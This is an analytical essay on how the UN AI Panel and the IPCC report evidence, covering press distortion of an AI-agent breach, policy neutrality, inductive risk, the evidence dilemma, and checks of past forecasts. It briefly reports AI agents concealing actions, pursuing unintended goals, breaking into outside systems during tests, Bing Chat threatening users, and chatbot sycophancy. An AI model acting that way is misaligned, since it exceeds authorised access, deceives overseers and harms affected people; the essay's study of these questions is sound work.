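The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), fairly describes the brief's limits. The Panel separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. It does not predict severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

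These limits come after a much more quotable passage. The Panel first gives the "default interpretation", that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It then raises what it considers a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It writes that this leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. In the next sentence, which begins "In simple terms", the Panel states that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". That sentence is supposed to explain the previous one, but it makes a stronger claim because it states as fact what the previous one left open.

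Reporters picked up the verb and changed its subject:

| Outlet | What is "unravelling" |
|---|---|
| Panel's press release | "the traditional model of safeguarding" |
| Xinhua | "traditional safeguards for AI agents" |
| Global Issues, from UN News | "current firewalls" |
| The News International | "AI safety" |

Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) stays close to the release but leaves out the sentence about not predicting severe loss of control. Global Issues used the word "firewall", which is a specific device that filters network traffic, but the release doesn't mention one. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is 'unravelling'* (2026) makes the broadest claim. AI safety includes everything from filtering a chatbot's answers to checking medical software, and one security breach can't show that all of it is failing. The quotation marks around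 "unravelling" are accurate, but they make the rest of the headline look like the Panel's words too.

The release also quotes Bengio as saying that three risk factors came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents did enter real systems, but they did so during a test.

Some critics objected to the brief itself. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They think this turns a question of company liability into a technical mystery, and they ask why the Panel picked this incident for its first brief.

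The press release supports them in part. The Panel mentions the neglected security practices and calls them the immediate lesson, but gives more weight to the agents' goals. That emphasis affects policy even if every fact is right, because a government that blames the company will think of fines and inspections, while one that blames the model will think of research on training methods. Both explanations can be true, since a company can be careless with an agent that also has goals nobody intended.

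The release seems rushed. A quotation from Panel member Qinghua Lu repeats, almost word for word, a sentence about adapting existing safeguards and developing new ones. That sentence is probably the source of Global Issues' headline that the Panel "calls for stronger safeguards".

### Summaries of climate reports

The IPCC spends far longer on its summaries. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of summaries from the IPCC's fifth assessment in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). IPCC authors revised the text heavily in several rounds before governments met to approve it line by line, and it grew longer during the approval sessions. At the launch, Bengio cited the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries as a reason to keep evidence and policy apart.

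One benefit of repeated revision, though, is that many people compare the summary with the chapters. IPCC authors also print the relevant section number after each finding in the summary. Anyone who had to write "section 3.3" after the UN Panel's sentence about new jobs would probably have noticed the references to 1940 and the United States in that section.

In *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage* (2016), Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues used software to score IPCC summaries and press coverage from 1990 to 2014 for readability and emotional language. The summaries were hard to read throughout, despite the IPCC's efforts to communicate better. Coverage in scientific magazines and quality newspapers became both more readable and more emotive. Officials who give up on a difficult summary may therefore get their climate science from more emotive press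 coverage instead.

Scores like these say little about which sentences will travel. A common one, the Flesch reading ease score, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. Although the formula is meant for longer passages, it rates the caveat in the September press release as easier to read than the sentence with "unravelling". The "unravelling" sentence has 10 words and 20 syllables and scores about 27, which counts as very difficult. The caveat, in which the Panel declines to predict severe loss of control, has 22 words and 34 syllables and scores about 54. Xinhua put the harder sentence in its headline and left out the easier one, so plainer wording alone would probably not have got the caveat reported. Putting it in the same sentence as "unravelling" would have given it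 a better chance.

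## Informing policy without recommending it

In September, Global Issues reported that the UN Panel "calls for stronger safeguards". The Panel's mandate does not allow such calls, because its reports must be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. The Panel may give governments information they need to make a decision, such as how often a safeguard fails, but may not recommend what to decide.

The IPCC promises to stay neutral on policy as well as to avoid prescribing it. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, Mahony's history of the rule, opens with the IPCC's description of its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". An author can avoid prescribing by removing every "should". Neutrality is much harder, because a finding that a safeguard doesn't work will hurt whoever proposed the safeguard, however carefully the author words the finding.

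### Where the IPCC drew the line

In the IPCC's first assessment, finished in 1990, one of its working groups openly debated policy options. Several developing countries, whose experts were outnumbered, didn't want climate policy made there, and governments moved the negotiations to a separate committee. After that, the IPCC increasingly presented itself as purely scientific.

IPCC authors soon found that they disagreed with governments about where science ends. Under the UN climate treaty, countries are to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and in 2001 the IPCC authors published a chart to help governments decide what that meant. The chart, nicknamed "burning embers" for its bands of deepening colour, showed how much warming they thought would cause various kinds of harm. A reviewer for the American government objected that even suggesting science could inform the judgement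 came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the danger would begin at less warming than the chart showed. When the IPCC revised the chapter for its next assessment, an American reviewer thought it verged on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted more about the 2°C target.

Mahony concludes that nobody can permanently settle the boundary between informing policy and recommending it, because countries disagree about where it lies. Authors can also steer a decision just by listing options. For the IPCC's fifth assessment, modellers prepared scenarios that met climate targets using a largely unproven technology, which burns plants for energy and buries the carbon. The IPCC didn't recommend building it, but governments have since added it to their plans, and critics say that more radical options were never listed.

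So authors can keep the rule of informing policy without recommending it if the rule only forbids telling governments what to do, but not if it also forbids influencing their choice.

### How sure is sure enough

Even authors who recommend nothing must decide when the evidence is strong enough to state a finding. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that this decision is partly ethical. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must judge whether it is probable enough to accept, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

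A small calculation shows how the cost of mistakes sets the standard of proof. Suppose a panel must decide whether to warn a government about a danger that has probability *p* of being real, and that the government will act on any warning. A false alarm costs *F*, mostly in needless restrictions. A missed danger costs *M*, the extra damage that a warning would have prevented. On average, warning costs (1 − *p*)*F* and silence costs *pM*, so a warning is justified when

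p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Cost of a missed danger (*M*) | Warn if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| £2 billion | £2 billion | 50% |
| £2 billion | £18 billion | 10% |
| £6 billion | £18 billion | 25% |
| £2 billion | £198 billion | 1% |

Scientists cannot fully measure *F* and *M*, because both depend on how people weigh lost income against lost lives, or harm to this generation against harm to the next. A panel that issues a warning has put some value on both, even if its members never discussed it.

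Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted much of this reasoning but thought it showed that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children. If a scientist simply declares it safe or unsafe, either the vet or the doctor gets the wrong advice. Reporting the probability that it contains live virus lets each of them decide. In the same way, a panel that only issues a warning makes the decision for the governments it advises. If it instead puts the danger at 15 per cent, a government that should act at 10 per cent can act, and one that should act at 25 per cent can wait.

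This argument is the best defence of the non-prescription rule, and also a good argument for the IPCC's likelihood scale. But Rudner had anticipated it. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15 per cent is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 15 per cent, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

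Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* gave a more practical answer nearly half a century after Rudner, pointing out that scientists make choices that affect the result long before they have a probability to report. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for tumours in their livers. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency and again for the paper industry, and got different tumour counts each time. In the paper industry's review, seven experts couldn't agree, so they voted and counted four out of seven as a "consensus". Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

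Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Calling them all cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while calling them all harmless could let people get ill. One remedy is to hide each rat's dose from the pathologists, so that their leanings affect every dose group alike. This couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers.

People who test AI agents also have to decide what to count. Suppose an agent clearly breaks a safety instruction in 10 of 1,000 runs and arguably breaks it in another 40. The violation rate is 1 per cent if the testers count only the clear cases and 5 per cent if they count them all. A government that would step in at 3 per cent will act on the higher figure but not the lower one, and a panel that reports either figure adopts the testers' judgement about which cases count.

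The testers should publish both rates, as a defender of Jeffrey could argue, but every study involves dozens of such choices, and no minister could use a panel's report that listed them all. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that, for practical reasons, science advisers have to make value judgements.

Douglas separates weighing the consequences of a mistake, which is legitimate, from seeing something in the data because one wants to, which isn't. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make. The UN Panel could be more precise about its own. When it warns that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey, it holds claims of safety to a standard close to certainty. It also withholds firm conclusions about jobs until the evidence improves. Both standards may be sensible, but the Panel doesn't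 explain why it chose them.

### The evidence dilemma, premise by premise

The choice of a standard of proof matters most when evidence is slow to arrive. This is the evidence dilemma of the two big AI assessments: act on weak evidence, or risk acting too late. On its own, it favours neither side. It becomes a case for acting early only if one adds some premises:

1. Serious harm may come before proof.
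2. Early action is cheap, or governments can reverse it.
3. Waiting has no comparable benefit.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give reasons to believe that AI may cause harm before there is proof of the danger. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it broke up in 1986, and they write that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a shuttle that failed on 28 per cent of its flights would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing nine in a row. But Challenger is an awkward example, because people ignored warnings they already had before its last launch.

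Their other examples fit better. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers couldn't learn from it. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people, and testers can easily check that it doesn't, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits. If governments act only on the evidence they have, they will tend to neglect problems that companies don't disclose or that researchers can't easily test for.

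In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They conclude that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates. They are right that a figure for an event without precedent is mostly guesswork. But as Jeffrey pointed out about statistics in general, the lack of a justified probability for a hypothesis doesn't mean that the reasonable degree of belief in it is zero.

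Without probabilities, a government could choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey called that rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism" but thought it suited some situations, and was sorry that nobody had worked out which ones. A single extreme scenario can determine which policy the rule selects, as it can when a government compares policies by regret.

Smaller harms can also come before larger ones. The breach of Hugging Face gave governments evidence about AI agents in real systems without causing a catastrophe. If most dangers first appear in incidents like this, waiting is safer than the dilemma suggests, but nobody knows whether they will.

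The premise that action is cheap or reversible has the least evidence. The UN Panel doesn't estimate what early rules would cost. It does offer some support by noting that nobody can withdraw an open model once a developer has released it for anyone to download. By contrast, a government can lift a three-month delay on such a release.

Rules can be hard to undo too. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder tumours. Congress blocked the ban and instead required a warning label, a cheap and reversible measure. Researchers eventually found that the tumours arose through a process that doesn't occur in people, but Congress didn't drop the label until 2000.

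The saccharin case also shows a gap in the historical argument against waiting for more evidence. Casper and colleagues describe how industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change called for more evidence to delay it. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter opposing an AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. The two are uncomfortably similar, but the danger was real in all four historical cases. A fair test would also count cases where demands for evidence prevented a needless ban.

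One benefit of waiting is better information, the value of which depends heavily on whether governments can reverse their actions. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that the danger is real. The government in the second row of the table above loses £2 billion from a false alarm and £18 billion from a missed danger. If it restricts the technology now, it loses an average of 0.85 × £2 billion = £1.7 billion to false alarms. If it never acts, it loses an average of 0.15 × £18 billion = £2.7 billion.

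Now suppose a one-year study would settle the question, and let *q* be the chance that a real danger strikes before the study ends. Waiting for the result costs an average of £2.7 billion × *q*. That is less than £1.7 billion if *q* is below 63 per cent, so waiting can be the better choice even if the harm would probably come before the result.

The answer changes if the £2 billion is spread evenly over ten years and the government would lift the restriction once the study found no danger. A false alarm would then waste only £0.2 billion, or £0.17 billion on average, and waiting would be better only if *q* were below about 6 per cent. Most of the case for acting early therefore depends on the premise with the least evidence.

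The calculation also assumes that somebody carries out the study. Casper and colleagues respond to calls for patience by arguing that evidence may never arrive if companies can keep it to themselves, so the first rules should be ones that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier AI bill, he insisted that policy "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He later signed a law of this kind, SB 53, which requires incident reports that will give the state more evidence for its next decision.

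Waiting also lets people use the technology in the meantime. The UN Panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, saving thousands of them from blindness. A rule that kept such a tool out of clinics would have done real harm. But the tool was built for one task, so a restriction on the most powerful general-purpose models need not apply to it.

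### How far the two camps disagree

The best-known statement of the evidence-first view is less strict than its critics sometimes suggest. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a "high evidentiary standard" where policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". A duty to report incidents commits a government to much less than a ban. Casper and colleagues mainly defend rules that increase transparency. Both groups could support compulsory incident reports, but they would probably disagree about measures between a reporting duty and a ban, such as a licence to train large models.

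Bommasani and colleagues also proposed milestones, ending with a blueprint that matches policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues find the milestones "extremely easy to agree with" but too vague, and worry that others could use them as an excuse for delay. They also complain that the article didn't disclose five authors' business interests in AI. The article later gained a note saying that several affiliations were missing. Undisclosed interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

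The people overlap as well. In 2025, Narayanan, Bommasani and 18 others published a further article on evidence-based AI policy in *Science*. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor all helped write the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. A team with such different views could more easily agree that governments face a dilemma than agree on how to resolve it.

Calling the choice between acting and waiting a dilemma may lead a minister to overlook measures that produce evidence, because the word suggests only two options. The Panel discusses some of these measures in the body of its report, including incident reporting and monitoring AI systems after release.

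### What the UN Panel says governance needs

The Panel presents the dilemma without taking a side, as its mandate requires. It is less careful elsewhere.

| Subject | The Panel's words | Is it a recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | "a step change that demands action" | Yes, though a vague one |
| Harmful chatbots | "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Yes, it favours legislation |
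| Manipulation and persuasion | "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | Yes, it ranks priorities and tells regulators where to aim |
| Laws and voluntary codes | "A balanced approach to AI governance would draw on a wide instrument spectrum" | In effect, since nobody wants to be unbalanced |
| Talks with AI developers | A UN-based platform is "one promising option" | Borderline |

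The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could defend the sentence on chatbots because it includes a purpose, to catch harmful responses and protect people's rights. The sentence can be read as a conditional statement that governments with this aim will need legal incentives, which the rule allows. But it would then be a factual claim that companies won't make their products safe enough without legal incentives, and the Panel cites no evidence for that there. The remark about a UN platform is milder, but readers may reasonably discount it because it comes from a UN body.

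Authors can also steer readers without recommending anything. The Panel points out that a complete ban on children's use of generative AI would get in the way of useful applications in education and health care, and wouldn't protect adults. Both points are about consequences, so they keep to the rule. But the passage leaves out the harm that a ban might prevent, although the Panel describes such harm at length elsewhere. A minister who read only this passage would come away opposed to a ban.

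None of these sentences names a law, an agency or a sum of money, so they leave governments almost as free as before. They are also of little use, because a minister can't do much with a demand for "action" except quote it to support an existing plan. The Panel would have done better with a conditional statement that readers could check, such as "Governments that want chatbots to flatter users less will achieve more by regulating how companies train them than by regulating individual replies." The Panel would have needed evidence to write that, and readers could have examined it and disagreed.

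### Who appears in the definition of AI

Authors also shape decisions when they define their subject. The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to produce outputs. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems and choose what they are for. On this view, governments that start from such a definition will focus on what AI does and forget to ask who made it do so.

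Salvaggio compares the wording with earlier definitions from the OECD and the European Union.

| Definition | Objectives | Are systems "designed"? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

The comparison partly supports the charge. Only the Panel leaves out objectives altogether. But the OECD removed "human-defined" three years earlier, so the Panel didn't begin the trend. Nor does the table show a steady drift, since the EU put design back in. There is also a technical reason to drop "human-defined". Modern systems pick up some of their aims from training data, and the term could exclude a system whose behaviour nobody specified.

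In the rest of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI often says who is responsible. It writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that developers play a "decisive role" in safety. Salvaggio approvingly quotes the panel's statement that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions", but argues that much of the report undermines that statement.

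The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment, which suggests that the chatbots came up with this themselves. But companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A legislator who doesn't know this may not see that they can ask companies to change the training.

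Salvaggio also writes that the case studies use language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. That is only roughly true, because one of the Panel's boxes describes a trial in Türkiye in which a chatbot tutor that gave hints raised pupils' scores in practice sessions by 127 per cent.

The law can hold people and companies responsible for AI even if the definition of AI doesn't mention them. Carmakers have to recall cars with faulty brakes, though a definition of a car needn't mention carmakers. The EU's AI Act separately defines the companies that provide and use AI systems and gives them duties, so it would work much the same if its definition of an AI system didn't say that such systems are designed. Salvaggio's worry applies more to readers who take their idea of AI from the Panel's opening pages and never get to the law. For them, the Panel could have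 added a sentence saying that companies and other developers choose the data, the training methods and most of the goals.

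## Whether assessments err towards alarm or caution

Authors who want governments to act have a reason to make a danger look large. If this shapes their reports, events should usually turn out milder than predicted (the alarm hypothesis). But authors also want to look credible and have to agree with one another, so they may leave out claims that sound extreme. If these pressures are stronger, events should usually turn out worse than predicted (the caution hypothesis).

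The need to agree can push a report towards alarm or caution, depending on what its authors are trying to agree on. Suppose five experts put the maximum possible sea-level rise this century at 40, 50, 60, 80 and 200 centimetres (the figures are invented). The panel will report 40 if it gives the largest rise that all five consider possible, and 200 if it gives a ceiling that all five accept.

Some of the IPCC's projections are more than 30 years old, so researchers can compare them with what happened. The AI reports are at most two and a half years old, but researchers can already check parts of them.

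### The case that climate scientists understate

In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint and objectivity, and so require more evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones. They reviewed several earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations and found that the projections were mostly accurate or too low. The IPCC had also left some dangers out of its projections. Frozen soils hold about 1,670 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, but no IPCC projection at the time included the greenhouse gases that thawing soils would release.

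A good example of how scientists learn caution comes from research on the ozone layer. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did form in 2011.

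Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the IPCC's published figures. This is more direct evidence for the caution hypothesis than a projection that turned out too low, which could have many causes. But it is one person's impression of what other people believed.

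In their view, fear of political attack can't fully explain this reluctance, because scientists also show it where no industry or party has anything at stake. In the 1980s, for example, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. One palaeontologist said colleagues preferred whichever explanation caused "minimum astonishment".

The argument has several problems. The comparisons that Brysse and colleagues reviewed overlap, and most of them include sea level, so they provide less independent support than their number suggests. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated warming and the rate of sea-level rise. In 2007 the IPCC made somewhat stronger claims about hurricanes than a group of ten specialists did three years later. Underestimates can also have causes other than caution. The IPCC left future changes in ice flow out of its 2007 sea-level range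 because its models could not reproduce them, and several IPCC authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgement they could make with the information they had.

### Sea level and temperature

Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012), in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, found that satellites had measured sea level rising by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate was 2.0. The measurement could be off by about 0.5 millimetres either way, too little to explain the gap. They concluded that the IPCC's sea-level projections for the rest of this century might also be too low.

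The IPCC's 1996 report did much better. It projected that the sea would rise almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*.

| IPCC report | Period | IPCC figure | Observed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 30 years from the mid-1990s | almost 8 cm | 9 cm | about 11% |
| 2001 | 1993–2011 | 2.0 mm a year | 3.2 mm a year | 38% |
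| 2007 (models run for past decades) | 1961–2003 | 1.2 mm a year | 1.8 mm a year | 33% |

All three figures are too low, and the 1996 projection was as close as it was partly by luck. According to Tulane University, the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre short, the IPCC must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimetre. A reader who checked only the total would have trusted the ice-sheet forecast too much, and ice sheets could do the most damage later.

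The observed rise was also within the range the IPCC had published, though near the top. A planner who had prepared for the whole range, rather than just the central figure, would have been ready.

Temperature projections do not lean towards caution. Rahmstorf and colleagues found that warming closely followed the IPCC's central projections after removing the short-term effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific.

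In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 against observed temperatures up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observations, four predicted too much warming and three too little. The researchers found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

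Some of the misses came from wrong guesses about emissions. A climate model calculates how much the planet warms for a given forcing, meaning the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. Its authors must also assume how fast the forcing will grow, which depends on economies and governments. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing:

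implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. In the 1990 IPCC report, the assumed forcing grew 55 per cent faster than the actual forcing. Dividing the projected warming of 0.31°C a decade by 1.55 gives 0.20°C a decade, which is roughly what the model would have produced with the actual forcing. After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

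The correction is fair to the physicists, but someone who planned with the 1990 report had only the uncorrected projection. "Consistent" is also a lenient standard, because it requires only that the difference between projection and observation could plausibly be zero, and a short, noisy record makes that easier to meet. Only three of the 17 projections came from IPCC assessments and the rest came from individual papers, so the study is better evidence about climate models than about how a committee reports them.

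### Cautious words

Researchers can also look for caution in the wording. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 volume on physical science. In the summary for policymakers, 59 per cent of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58 per cent of the likelihood terms were only "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms made up no more than 8 per cent in any part of the volume. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues called this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate.

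But modest wording is conservative only if the evidence justified stronger wording, which a word count can't show. The summary had 120 likelihood terms, about 70 of which were "likely" or "unlikely". Suppose all 70 were predictions that something was "likely", which in practice usually means 66 to 90 per cent. If 50 came true, the wording was well chosen, but if 68 did, it was too cautious. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues did not compare the terms with outcomes.

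The comparison with scientific agreement is also uneven. Nearly all climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, but they can be much less sure how rainfall will change in one region. "Medium confidence" should therefore appear often in a volume full of such details. IPCC reports may also state well-established facts without any qualifier, and the count leaves these out.

The climate record therefore supports the caution hypothesis for sea level, which official projections underestimated, but not for temperature. The 1990 report predicted too much warming, so a minister who assumed that every official projection was too low would have been even further off.

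### Ten claims about AI

The AI reports have no such record yet, but some of their claims can be compared with what was known by early December 2026. The ten claims in the table cover capabilities, misuse, elections, jobs and loss of control, with at least two from each of the four reports. They are hand-picked and lean towards prominent claims on which later events have some bearing.

This section compares statements about what AI could already do with the facts at publication, and forecasts with the facts in December 2026. A claim is "too high" if it overstated a capability or a harm, and "too low" if it understated one.

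| Report | Claim | What was known later | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | No known case involving the models of that time | Right |
| May 2024 | AI disinformation could seriously affect politics | No proof that it changed a national result in 2024 | Uncheckable |
| January 2025 | The main text's account of how well AI reasons | A new model did far better before publication | Too low |
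| January 2025 | By the end of 2026, some models will use about 100 times the training computation of 2023's largest, if trends continue | Leading companies rarely publish the figure | Uncheckable |
| February 2026 | AI agents reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks | Tests from late 2025 agree | Right |
| February 2026 | AI reaches gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad | Results from 2025 agree | Right |
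| February 2026 | Tests "could not rule out" that new models would help novices make biological weapons | Size of the effect still unknown | Uncheckable |
| July 2026 | Agents will soon do programming work that takes people days or weeks, if the trend continues | Agents did such work under supervision | Right |
| July 2026 | Deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections | Experts dispute the main cases | Too high |
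| July 2026 | No confident conclusion yet about AI's effect on jobs | Studies still disagree | Right |

Some of these marks are debatable. The claim about novices correctly describes what companies' tests showed. It is marked uncheckable because readers will take it as a warning about weapons, and nobody has established how much the models help.

### Benchmarks that went out of date

The January 2025 report was out of date by the time it was published on 29 January. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024, and in between OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach.

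The test was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. o3 scored about 76 per cent within the organisers' cost limit, and about 88 per cent with 172 times as much computation. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI reported a score of about 25 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. But the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10 per cent when the research group Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, and Epoch used less computation and a different selection of problems. The main text of the January report understated AI's abilities, while OpenAI's figures overstated those of the model people could buy.

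The half-hour figure in the 2026 edition also depends on the success rate required. It matches a strict measure by METR, the length of programming task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. By METR's usual 50 per cent standard, one of the best models of November 2025 could handle tasks of about two hours and 40 minutes, roughly five times as long. Bengio and colleagues could have used the longer figure, which is based on the same test results, to impress readers. They chose the more cautious one, which suits the word "reliably".

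The olympiad result became outdated even faster. In October 2026, eight months after the report, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). But research problems are a different test from an olympiad, where contestants get nine hours for six problems that somebody has already solved. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. It may still fail on most of the problems a mathematician gives it.

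Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents had reached the top 5 per cent in cyber security competitions. Two months later Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found real flaws in widely used software. The competition score was a poor guide to how soon AI would be useful to attackers and defenders, because a competition puzzle has a known answer and someone searching real software doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find.

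The delay between research and reading makes assessments understate capabilities even if their authors are neither cautious nor alarmist. The 2026 edition covered evidence from before December 2025, so an official who opened it in December 2026 was reading about systems at least a year old. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, it would have grown in that time from half an hour to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 4 hours. A reader who found the report's figures too low might suspect its authors of timidity when the cause was the delay.

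The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI avoided this problem by reporting a trend and saying where it would lead if it continued. Its forecast that AI would do programming work that takes people days or weeks soon looked sound. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising an AI model. But translating an existing program is a well-defined job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research work, none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task.

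### Harms that stayed small or unproven

Many people expected AI fakes to disrupt the national elections of 2024. The May 2024 report warned that AI disinformation could have serious political consequences, but added that experts debated how effective such campaigns are. Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 examples of AI in elections and found that half were not meant to deceive.

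These findings make "heavily influenced" too strong a conclusion for an assessment. They don't rule out an effect from the fakes, because nobody can rerun an election without them and fact-checkers don't see most private messages.

Authors who concentrate on dramatic dangers can overstate those and overlook mundane ones in the same chapter. Testers found one mundane problem before the American midterm elections of November 2026, when they asked seven chatbots how and where to vote and 14 per cent of October's answers were wrong or out of date (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, November 2026).

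The UN Panel was right to be cautious about jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. So far, a report would have been wrong to announce mass unemployment or to tell young programmers not to worry.

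Assessments of biological weapons risk are harder to judge. If no attack happens, that may be because the models help very little, because the companies' safeguards work, or because few people want to try.

Loss of control has become less remote since the first report. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests at several developers. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four such cases, in which it had told its models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. These cases don't show that the May 2024 claim was wrong, because they involved much newer models and none is known to have left people unable to regain control.

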